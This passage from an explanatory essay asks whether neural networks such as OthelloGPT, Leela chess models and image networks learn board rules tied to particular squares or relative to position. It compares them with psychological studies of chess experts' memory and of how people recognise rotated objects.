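When rotations and reflections of a pattern are counted as one class, the 672 patterns along rows and columns form 84 classes and the 364 diagonal patterns form 56, for a total of 140. The reduction is less than eightfold because a pattern on one of the board's two long diagonals stays the same when reflected in that diagonal, so it has only four versions.

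Treating shifted lines as equivalent reduces the number of rules more, leaving 48 oriented relative rules, one for each combination of eight directions and six lengths. If direction doesn't matter either, there are 12 rules, one for each combination of length and line type (straight or diagonal).

OthelloGPT learns hundreds of rules where 12 relative ones would do, but a reader of the 2024 project's online report argued that relative rules would not necessarily save a transformer any computation. The network has to find all the legal moves at once, so it would still need to check for each relative pattern everywhere it could occur. Repeating 12 rules across the board takes about as many checks as using 1,036 separate ones.

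The objection is stronger for OthelloGPT than for other designs because its tokens are moves, so a single vector has to hold the whole board. Its neurons use the same weights at every move, but not at every square. The weights that read B4 from the vector can't also read B5, so a pattern needs separate weights for each position on the board. In a convolutional network, or a transformer with one token per square, the same weights can check for a pattern at every square. The network still makes many checks, but it only has to learn each pattern once.

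OthelloGPT also has plenty of neurons for separate rules, with 2,048 in each of its eight layers, or about 16 for every pattern. Gradient descent, the usual training method, doesn't directly reward a network for using fewer neurons.

The same reader pointed out another obstacle to a simple capture algorithm. Working out a capture requires the board as it stood before the move, but the network finishes computing that board only in its later layers, too late for the early layers to use it when processing the current move. The network therefore has to build each new board partly from unfinished versions of earlier ones, which may be why it relies on rough rules that later layers correct.

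### Whether symmetric squares have matching neurons

None of these studies tests whether OthelloGPT has matching neurons for symmetric squares. A test could start with the rule for A4. The symmetries of Othello's starting position map the line from A4 down to D4 onto three others: E0 to E3, D7 to D4 and H3 to E3. An experimenter could look for neurons that respond to these lines as neuron 421 responds to the line from A4 to D4.

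A network could have matching neurons for all four lines without sharing one rule among them. The starting position and the capture rule are symmetric, and the training moves were random, so all four lines appear equally often and behave alike. The network could learn four separate rules that match only because it learned each from equivalent examples. Missing or very different neurons would be more informative, because they would show that it had learned each line separately.

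Lee and colleagues come closest to testing for shared spatial structure. The usual probes for OthelloGPT use 192 separate directions, one for each combination of square and state. Lee and colleagues instead trained a probe that combines a code for the square with a code for its state. It also reached 99% accuracy, with 57.5% as many weights.

The codes for the squares partly reproduced the geometry of the board. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours in the code were also its neighbours on the board. The gaps in row and column between two squares explained 54% of the variation in their codes' similarity. For a comparison probe trained on artificial vectors for the same board positions, the figure was 24%, so the game positions alone don't account for the result.

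OthelloGPT has therefore learned something about the squares' relative positions, even though it began with no information about which were neighbours. This doesn't show that it applies the same rule to different squares, because a network can represent B4 and B5 similarly and still use different neurons to decide who owns each. Lee and colleagues also say they are not claiming that the network itself works with separate codes for squares and states.

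*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a Sudoku transformer whose representations are organised by the groups of cells that the rules constrain, such as rows and columns. This is more abstract than one feature per cell, but each row or column is still a fixed set of positions on the grid.

In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) made a small behavioural comparison using language models with up to 1.5 billion weights, trained to choose tic-tac-toe moves. On symmetric versions of the same board, the models chose corresponding moves 56.7% of the time when the training data had included all the versions, and 57.7% when it had included none. Seeing every version didn't make the models more consistent. Some boards have several equally good moves, so not every mismatch is a mistake.

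Nagar and Tan also found that the models' internal representations hardly grouped boards by symmetry. In one middle layer, their measure of separation was 12 for symmetry, compared with 2,330 for how far the game had progressed. This is weaker evidence than the choice of moves, because an equivariant network's representation rotates with the board, so the representations of a board and its rotated copy need not be close together.

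### Leela's attention to piece moves

Leela's transformer networks have one token for each of the 64 squares and apply the same neurons and attention heads to all of them. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a version with 15 layers and 360 attention heads. They inspected the heads on random positions and identified 22 that mainly connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 that do the same for bishops and 29 for rooks.

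These heads also affect which moves Leela chooses. Jenner and colleagues used chess puzzles in which the best line of play lasts more than three moves, counting each player's turn as a move. They blocked information from the square where the third move would end, but only in the heads for the piece making that move. In 60% of the puzzles, this reduced the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to about 18%. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

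*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* reports the same kind of specialisation in a later network. Most of its heads follow the movement of one type of piece, and keep doing so even when no such piece is left on the board. Another head connects squares of the same colour, a relation that holds anywhere on the board and in any direction.

A knight head also appears to follow a relative rule, since it connects squares a knight's move apart anywhere on the board. But some of this geometry is supplied in the input. In the version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied, each square's token includes a list of the squares that some piece could reach from it in one move. The network still had to learn to separate knight moves from the others.

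The network could also have learned the knight moves one by one, since it generates an attention bias for every pair of squares. The board has 336 ordered pairs that are a knight's move apart, so a regular pattern of attention could come from one shared relation or from 336 separately learned connections. Training a network on games in which knights never visit one corner, and then placing a knight there, would help distinguish the two.

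Learning each square separately seems to work reasonably well in chess if there is enough data. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* compares three ways of encoding position in small networks trained on 53 million games. The network with a separate embedding for each square predicted 57.44% of moves correctly. Relative biases raised this to 58.23%, and a more flexible scheme raised it to 59.27%. Switching from the first scheme to the last improved accuracy slightly more than doubling the network's size would.

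In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for finer units than whole heads. They trained another network to break Leela's computation into features that are active on only a few squares at a time. One feature marks squares that the player's own knight can reach. Every square it marked in their sample was correct, but it marked only 61.3% of the squares the knight could reach. A similar feature for bishops was correct for 98.7% of the squares it marked and found 85.8% of the reachable squares. These averages don't show whether the missed squares lie in particular places or directions, which would be a sign of a rule tied to coordinates or direction.

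Some of Leela's connections depend on the role a square plays in the game. Jenner and colleagues found a head in layer 12 that often passes information from the square where the third move will end to the one where the first will end. In 29.8% of the puzzles, this was the strongest of the head's 4,096 connections. The positions of the two squares and the distance between them can vary from puzzle to puzzle, so neither coordinates nor a fixed displacement can describe the connection.

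Jenner and colleagues also describe an input format that helps to explain why Leela is consistent when the two sides exchange colours. Their version labels each piece as the player's or the opponent's and turns the board so that the player to move is always on the same side, which builds the symmetry between White and Black into the input. The format does nothing similar for quarter-turns, so Leela can have piece-movement heads and still evaluate rotated boards inconsistently.

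### Position information in image networks

A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, but it can still encode absolute position. Two 2020 papers, one by Islam and colleagues and the other by Kayhan and van Gemert, showed that padding makes this possible.

Zero padding can give a network information about position. Suppose every pixel of a picture has the value 1, the network pads the border with zeros, and a 3×3 filter adds up the nine values under it. The result is 9 in the middle of the picture, 6 along the edges and 4 in the corners, so the filter's output varies with position even though the picture is uniform.

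At first, this signal reaches only the outermost pixels. Each further 3×3 layer can carry it one step inwards, so reaching the middle of a picture 224 pixels wide would take more than a hundred layers. Subsampling shortens the distance. After five halvings, the map is seven cells wide, and its central cell is three steps from the border.

Information about position can survive averaging over all places at the end of the network. An earlier layer could combine evidence of a wheel with evidence that the picture's left edge is nearby, producing a feature that responds only to wheels on the left. The average would not record where that feature occurred, but it would still show that the picture contained a wheel on the left. A convolutional network can therefore learn rules tied to absolute coordinates even without a final layer that has separate weights for each place.

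Vision transformers usually receive position information directly through their embeddings, but a network may not depend on it much. In the segmentation test described earlier, DINOv2 did almost as well without its position embeddings.

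## How people compare

Psychologists have debated whether chess experts remember a familiar group of pieces together with its squares, or only how the pieces relate to one another. The debate began decades before researchers found rules about particular squares in OthelloGPT. Recall experiments mostly suggest that memory is tied to squares, and even masters seem to rely on this kind of memory. Experiments with rotated objects suggest that people handle unfamiliar orientations partly by taking more time.

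### Chunks

After looking at a position from a real game for five seconds, a chess master can put most of the pieces back from memory, while a weaker player manages far fewer. If the pieces stand on random squares, the master's advantage nearly disappears. Chase and Simon explained both results in 1973 with *chunks*, familiar groups of pieces that a player stores in long-term memory and recalls as units. *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill* (Gong, Ericsson and Moxley, 2015) summarises the theory: experts can hold no more chunks in short-term memory than novices, but their chunks contain more pieces.

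Simon and Gilmartin estimated from a computer simulation that a chess master knows about 50,000 chunks. Holding argued in 1985 that this was too many, because one chunk could serve for the same group of pieces anywhere on the board. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, illustrate his view with a bishop that attacks a knight from one direction while a pawn protects the knight from another. If the chunk specifies neither the squares nor the directions, it is a relative rule that applies in any orientation.

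Gobet and Simon defend the opposite view, that a chunk includes the squares its pieces stand on. They point out that the same group of pieces can play a very different role elsewhere on the board. On an otherwise empty board, a white bishop on e3 with a white pawn on d2 controls nine squares. If both pieces move three columns to the right and four rows up, the bishop stands on h7 and controls only one.

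On either view, a player has to know where the pieces stood to put them back. A recall experiment can therefore test only whether a group's location helps to make it familiar.

### Moved and mirrored positions

In work published in 1984 and 1994, Saariluoma tested this by dividing chess positions into four quadrants, exchanging two of them and showing players the result for five seconds. According to Gobet and Simon, the players remembered the unmoved quadrants well, though not as well as ordinary game positions. They remembered the exchanged quadrants worse than random positions. An exchanged quadrant keeps all its internal relations and their directions, so players should still have recognised it if their chunks stored only those.

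The exchange mixed up White's and Black's areas of the board, so players may have noticed the odd quadrants and concentrated on the others. That would not explain why recall was also close to the random level when all four quadrants moved, since no normal quadrant was left. Saariluoma then built hybrid positions from quadrants of four different games, keeping each quadrant in its original place, and players recalled these about as well as real positions. Breaking the links between quadrants therefore did little harm to recall, so the change of place is a more likely cause of the poor recall.

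Gobet and Simon reflected whole positions instead. Their 25 players saw each position for five seconds. The positions came from master games and had about 25 pieces each. Gobet and Simon left some unchanged and reflected others from top to bottom, exchanging the colours so that each side kept its usual half of the board. They reflected the rest from left to right, or in both ways.

They gave the same task to a program that had learned chunks from several thousand grandmaster positions. The program always stored each chunk with the squares its pieces occupied, such as a king on g1 behind pawns on f2, g2 and h2. The table shows the percentage of pieces recalled. It combines the versions with and without the exchange of colours, because the exchange did not reliably affect the players' recall. The program's figures are averages over 14 memory sizes.

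| | Not reflected left to right | Reflected left to right |
|---|---|---|
| Masters | 77.3 | 62.9 |
| Experts | 49.7 | 38.6 |
| Class A players | 34.5 | 27.5 |
| Program | 64.3 | 52.9 |

The left–right reflection lowered the players' scores by 10.3 percentage points on average and the program's by 11.4. One reason is that most players castle on the same side. After 20 moves, more than 80% of kings stand in the three right-hand columns, as seen from White's side, so the reflection moves them to squares where kings are rare.

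The program's similar loss shows that chunks tied to squares are enough to explain the players' results. However, a left–right reflection also reverses directions, so players with oriented relative chunks would also have failed to recognise some of them. Gobet and Simon regret that no transformation changes location while keeping both the relations between the pieces and their orientation. They did not simulate oriented relative chunks, which might have matched the players equally well.

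The players recalled reflected positions much better than random ones, but this isn't evidence of location-free chunks either. The program tied every chunk to specific squares and still recalled about half of the pieces in reflected positions. A large enough collection of such chunks will include many that also occur in those positions.

Waters and Gobet, in *Mental Imagery and Chunks*, avoided the problem with directions by moving every piece half a square diagonally, to a point where four squares meet. They tested 36 players, from weak amateurs to grandmasters, and recall was much poorer than for pieces in the middle of their squares. In their simulation, a player must mentally move each piece back to the centre of its square before recognising a chunk, which takes 125 milliseconds per piece. For 25 pieces, that would take just over three of the five seconds. The results fit this explanation,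 but the unusual display may also have made the positions harder to take in.

Mirror images also cause difficulty when people learn a combination of moves. In a *smothered mate*, a knight checkmates a king hemmed in by its own pieces. Didierjean, Cauzinille-Marmèche and Savina (1999) found that players could not generalise this pattern to its mirror image, as Lane and Gobet (2011) report in *Perception in Chess and Beyond*. The 1999 study's title refers to novices, so the study is weak evidence about experts. A mirror image changes both place and direction, so the result can't show which change caused the difficulty.

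Chess experts evidently still rely on memory of familiar placements. In Gobet and Simon's experiment, reflecting positions left to right reduced recall by about a fifth in all three groups, so the masters depended on familiar placements about as much as the weaker players. Gobet and Simon suggest that specific chunks are useful because players recognise them faster than general ones, which they would first have to fit to the position. They also accept that masters have some general chunks, such as the idea of a fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once.

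### Abstract roles

Linhares and Freitas (2010), in *Questioning Chase and Simon's (1973) “Perception in Chess”*, argued that memory for pieces on squares does not capture what matters most to experts. They described chess as a game of abstractions, such as pressure, open lines and old strategies adapted to new situations. In one example, every piece is shifted horizontally or vertically, and experts told them the result was "the very same position".

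Lane and Gobet, one of whom is an international chess master, replied that moving a whole position can change who wins. In this example, White wins from the original position. If all the pieces move down and to the left, Black has no legal move and the game is a draw by stalemate. If they move down and to the right, White wins only if the white king is on h7 or h8; otherwise the game is a draw.

Lane and Gobet also examine a smothered mate against a black king on b8, which works because the edge of the board limits the king's escape. If the key pieces move away from the corner, there is no checkmate, and in Lane and Gobet's shifted position, Black wins instead of White.

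These examples show that a player can't judge a whole position from the arrangement of its pieces alone. They don't show that memory stores coordinates, because a relative pattern can include the edge of the board, as those of Soemers and colleagues do. Lane and Gobet also concede that coding by location prevents some natural generalisations within a small area. For example, a player who learns that a white pawn on d4 can take a black knight on e5 should be able to apply this to a pawn on e4 and a knight on f5.

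Linhares and Brum had already tested abstract similarity in 2007 by asking chess players to sort 20 positions into pairs. The positions could be matched into ten pairs that each shared a strategic or tactical idea. Ten of the positions could also be matched into five pairs that looked almost identical but called for different play. Strong players paired the positions almost entirely by idea. Bilalić and Gobet objected that the instructions had told the players to do so.

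In *Categorization and Abstract Similarity in Chess*, León-Villagrá and Jäkel (2013) therefore repeated the experiment with 30 players, asking them to pair positions that "intuitively seemed similar". On average, the 16 stronger players chose 5.5 of the ten abstract pairs and 1.7 of the five visual ones, while the 14 weaker players chose 3.1 abstract pairs and 3.4 visual ones. This suggests that stronger players notice abstract similarities even without explicit instructions, but less consistently than the original experiment suggested. The procedure may still have encouraged abstract pairings, because everyone first had to evaluate each position and choose a move.

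The recall and pairing results are compatible. Gong and colleagues cite the psychologist Neil Charness's suggestion that skilled players have many kinds of representation and use different ones for different tasks. A player with five seconds to memorise a board may depend on familiar placements, while one with time to compare two positions can work out what they have in common.

### Recall and evaluation

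In a 1982 experiment by Holding and Reynolds, stronger chess players recalled random positions no better than weaker ones, but were better at searching for the best move in them. Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, reply that players also recognise patterns in the positions they imagine during a search, which a memory test on the starting position doesn't cover. Even if they are right, recall of a position doesn't measure how well a player can evaluate it.

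The tests on rotated boards compared evaluations by chess engines and language models, so the failures in those tests are not directly comparable with the players' poorer recall. A master who remembers fewer pieces from a reflected position might still evaluate it correctly with the board in view, which the recall experiments did not test.

### Time to turn an object

Practice can reduce people's dependence on a familiar orientation, much as data augmentation can for a network. In a 1975 study by Kolers and Perkins, which Gobet and Simon cite in their paper on distorted positions, people struggled to read upside-down or mirrored text at first, but after many hours of practice they read it at about normal speed.

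Even without such practice, people can often compare rotated objects if they have enough time. In 1971, Shepard and Metzler asked people to tell rotated cube figures from their mirror images. Khazoum and colleagues recount that people were usually right, and that their response time grew in proportion to the angle between the figures. The estimated speed of mental rotation was 60° per second, so a 120° difference would add about two seconds. Rotation in depth took people no longer than rotation within the picture plane, whereas networks in the training experiments generalised much worse to rotation in depth.

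Shepard and Metzler concluded that people rotate a mental image continuously. Khazoum and colleagues studied this in virtual reality with 19 people, four of whom they excluded for atypical behaviour. In one version of the task, people could turn one of the figures with a thumbstick, but the figure disappeared while it turned. They averaged only 1.05 turns per trial, each of about 73°, and usually left the two figures within 45° of each other before answering.

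Khazoum and colleagues conclude that people can jump between orientations and compare rough descriptions of the objects. Response times grew with the angle whether people turned the figure by hand or mentally, but the two processes may still differ. Whether people turn the object steadily or in jumps, they bring the two views into a similar orientation before comparing them, much as canonicalisation does.

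People also take longer to name a familiar object when it is tilted. Ollikka and colleagues cite a 1985 study by Jolicoeur in which the time people took to name sketches of everyday objects was proportional to how far the sketches were tilted from upright.

### People and networks with the same pictures

If recognising a turned object takes extra time, a very short look should cause more errors on turned objects than on upright ones. Ollikka and colleagues tested this with 24 people and 147 computer-drawn pictures of objects, some upright and some in unusual poses. People chose between two names for each object. Half the people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and the other half for 150. Flickering coloured noise immediately followed each picture to interrupt further processing. Everyone later saw the same pictures again without a time limit and took two seconds on average to answer.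 The table shows the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would give 50%.

| | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |

Limiting the view to 40 milliseconds lowered people's accuracy by about 8 percentage points on upright objects and 29 on rotated ones. This brought them close to the average of the vision networks. The models in the table date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

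The scores without a time limit may be slightly inflated, because people had seen the pictures before and could read the two names while looking. Neither advantage explains the difference between 40 and 150 milliseconds, so the longer view itself must have helped.

Mental rotation is unlikely to explain this improvement. At 60° per second, an extra 110 milliseconds would allow less than 7° of rotation. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people may instead use the time to gather more visual information, or that signals may pass back and forth between areas of the visual system. The coloured noise would interrupt such exchanges. The five vision networks process each picture in a single forward pass, so more viewing time can't improve their results.

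The choice of pictures put the networks at a disadvantage. Ollikka and colleagues chose 45 of the 96 pictures of turned objects because the network EfficientNet-L2 had named them wrongly, and they offered its wrong answer as the alternative to the correct one. The five vision networks, which did not include EfficientNet-L2, were right on 54.2% of these pictures and 80.0% of the other 51. People with unlimited time were nearly perfect on both sets, so the selection explains only part of the gap.

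People who saw the pictures for 40 milliseconds had nearly the same average score as the vision networks but made different mistakes. Ollikka and colleagues measured this with

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e)

where o is how often two viewers are both right or both wrong about the same picture, and e is how often this would happen by chance. If each viewer is right 70% of the time, e is 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. The value of κ was higher between two networks than between a network and people.

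The networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matchsticks, while people recognised it from its overall structure. People had more trouble telling a jellyfish from a lampshade, which has a similar outline. The short viewing time therefore made people less accurate, but it did not make them rely on the same features as the networks.

People may have seen most of these objects from many sides in everyday life, so their success without a time limit also doesn't show that they can recognise a familiar object in an orientation they have never seen. Shepard and Metzler's figures are better evidence on this point, because they were unfamiliar and people could still match them across large differences in angle.
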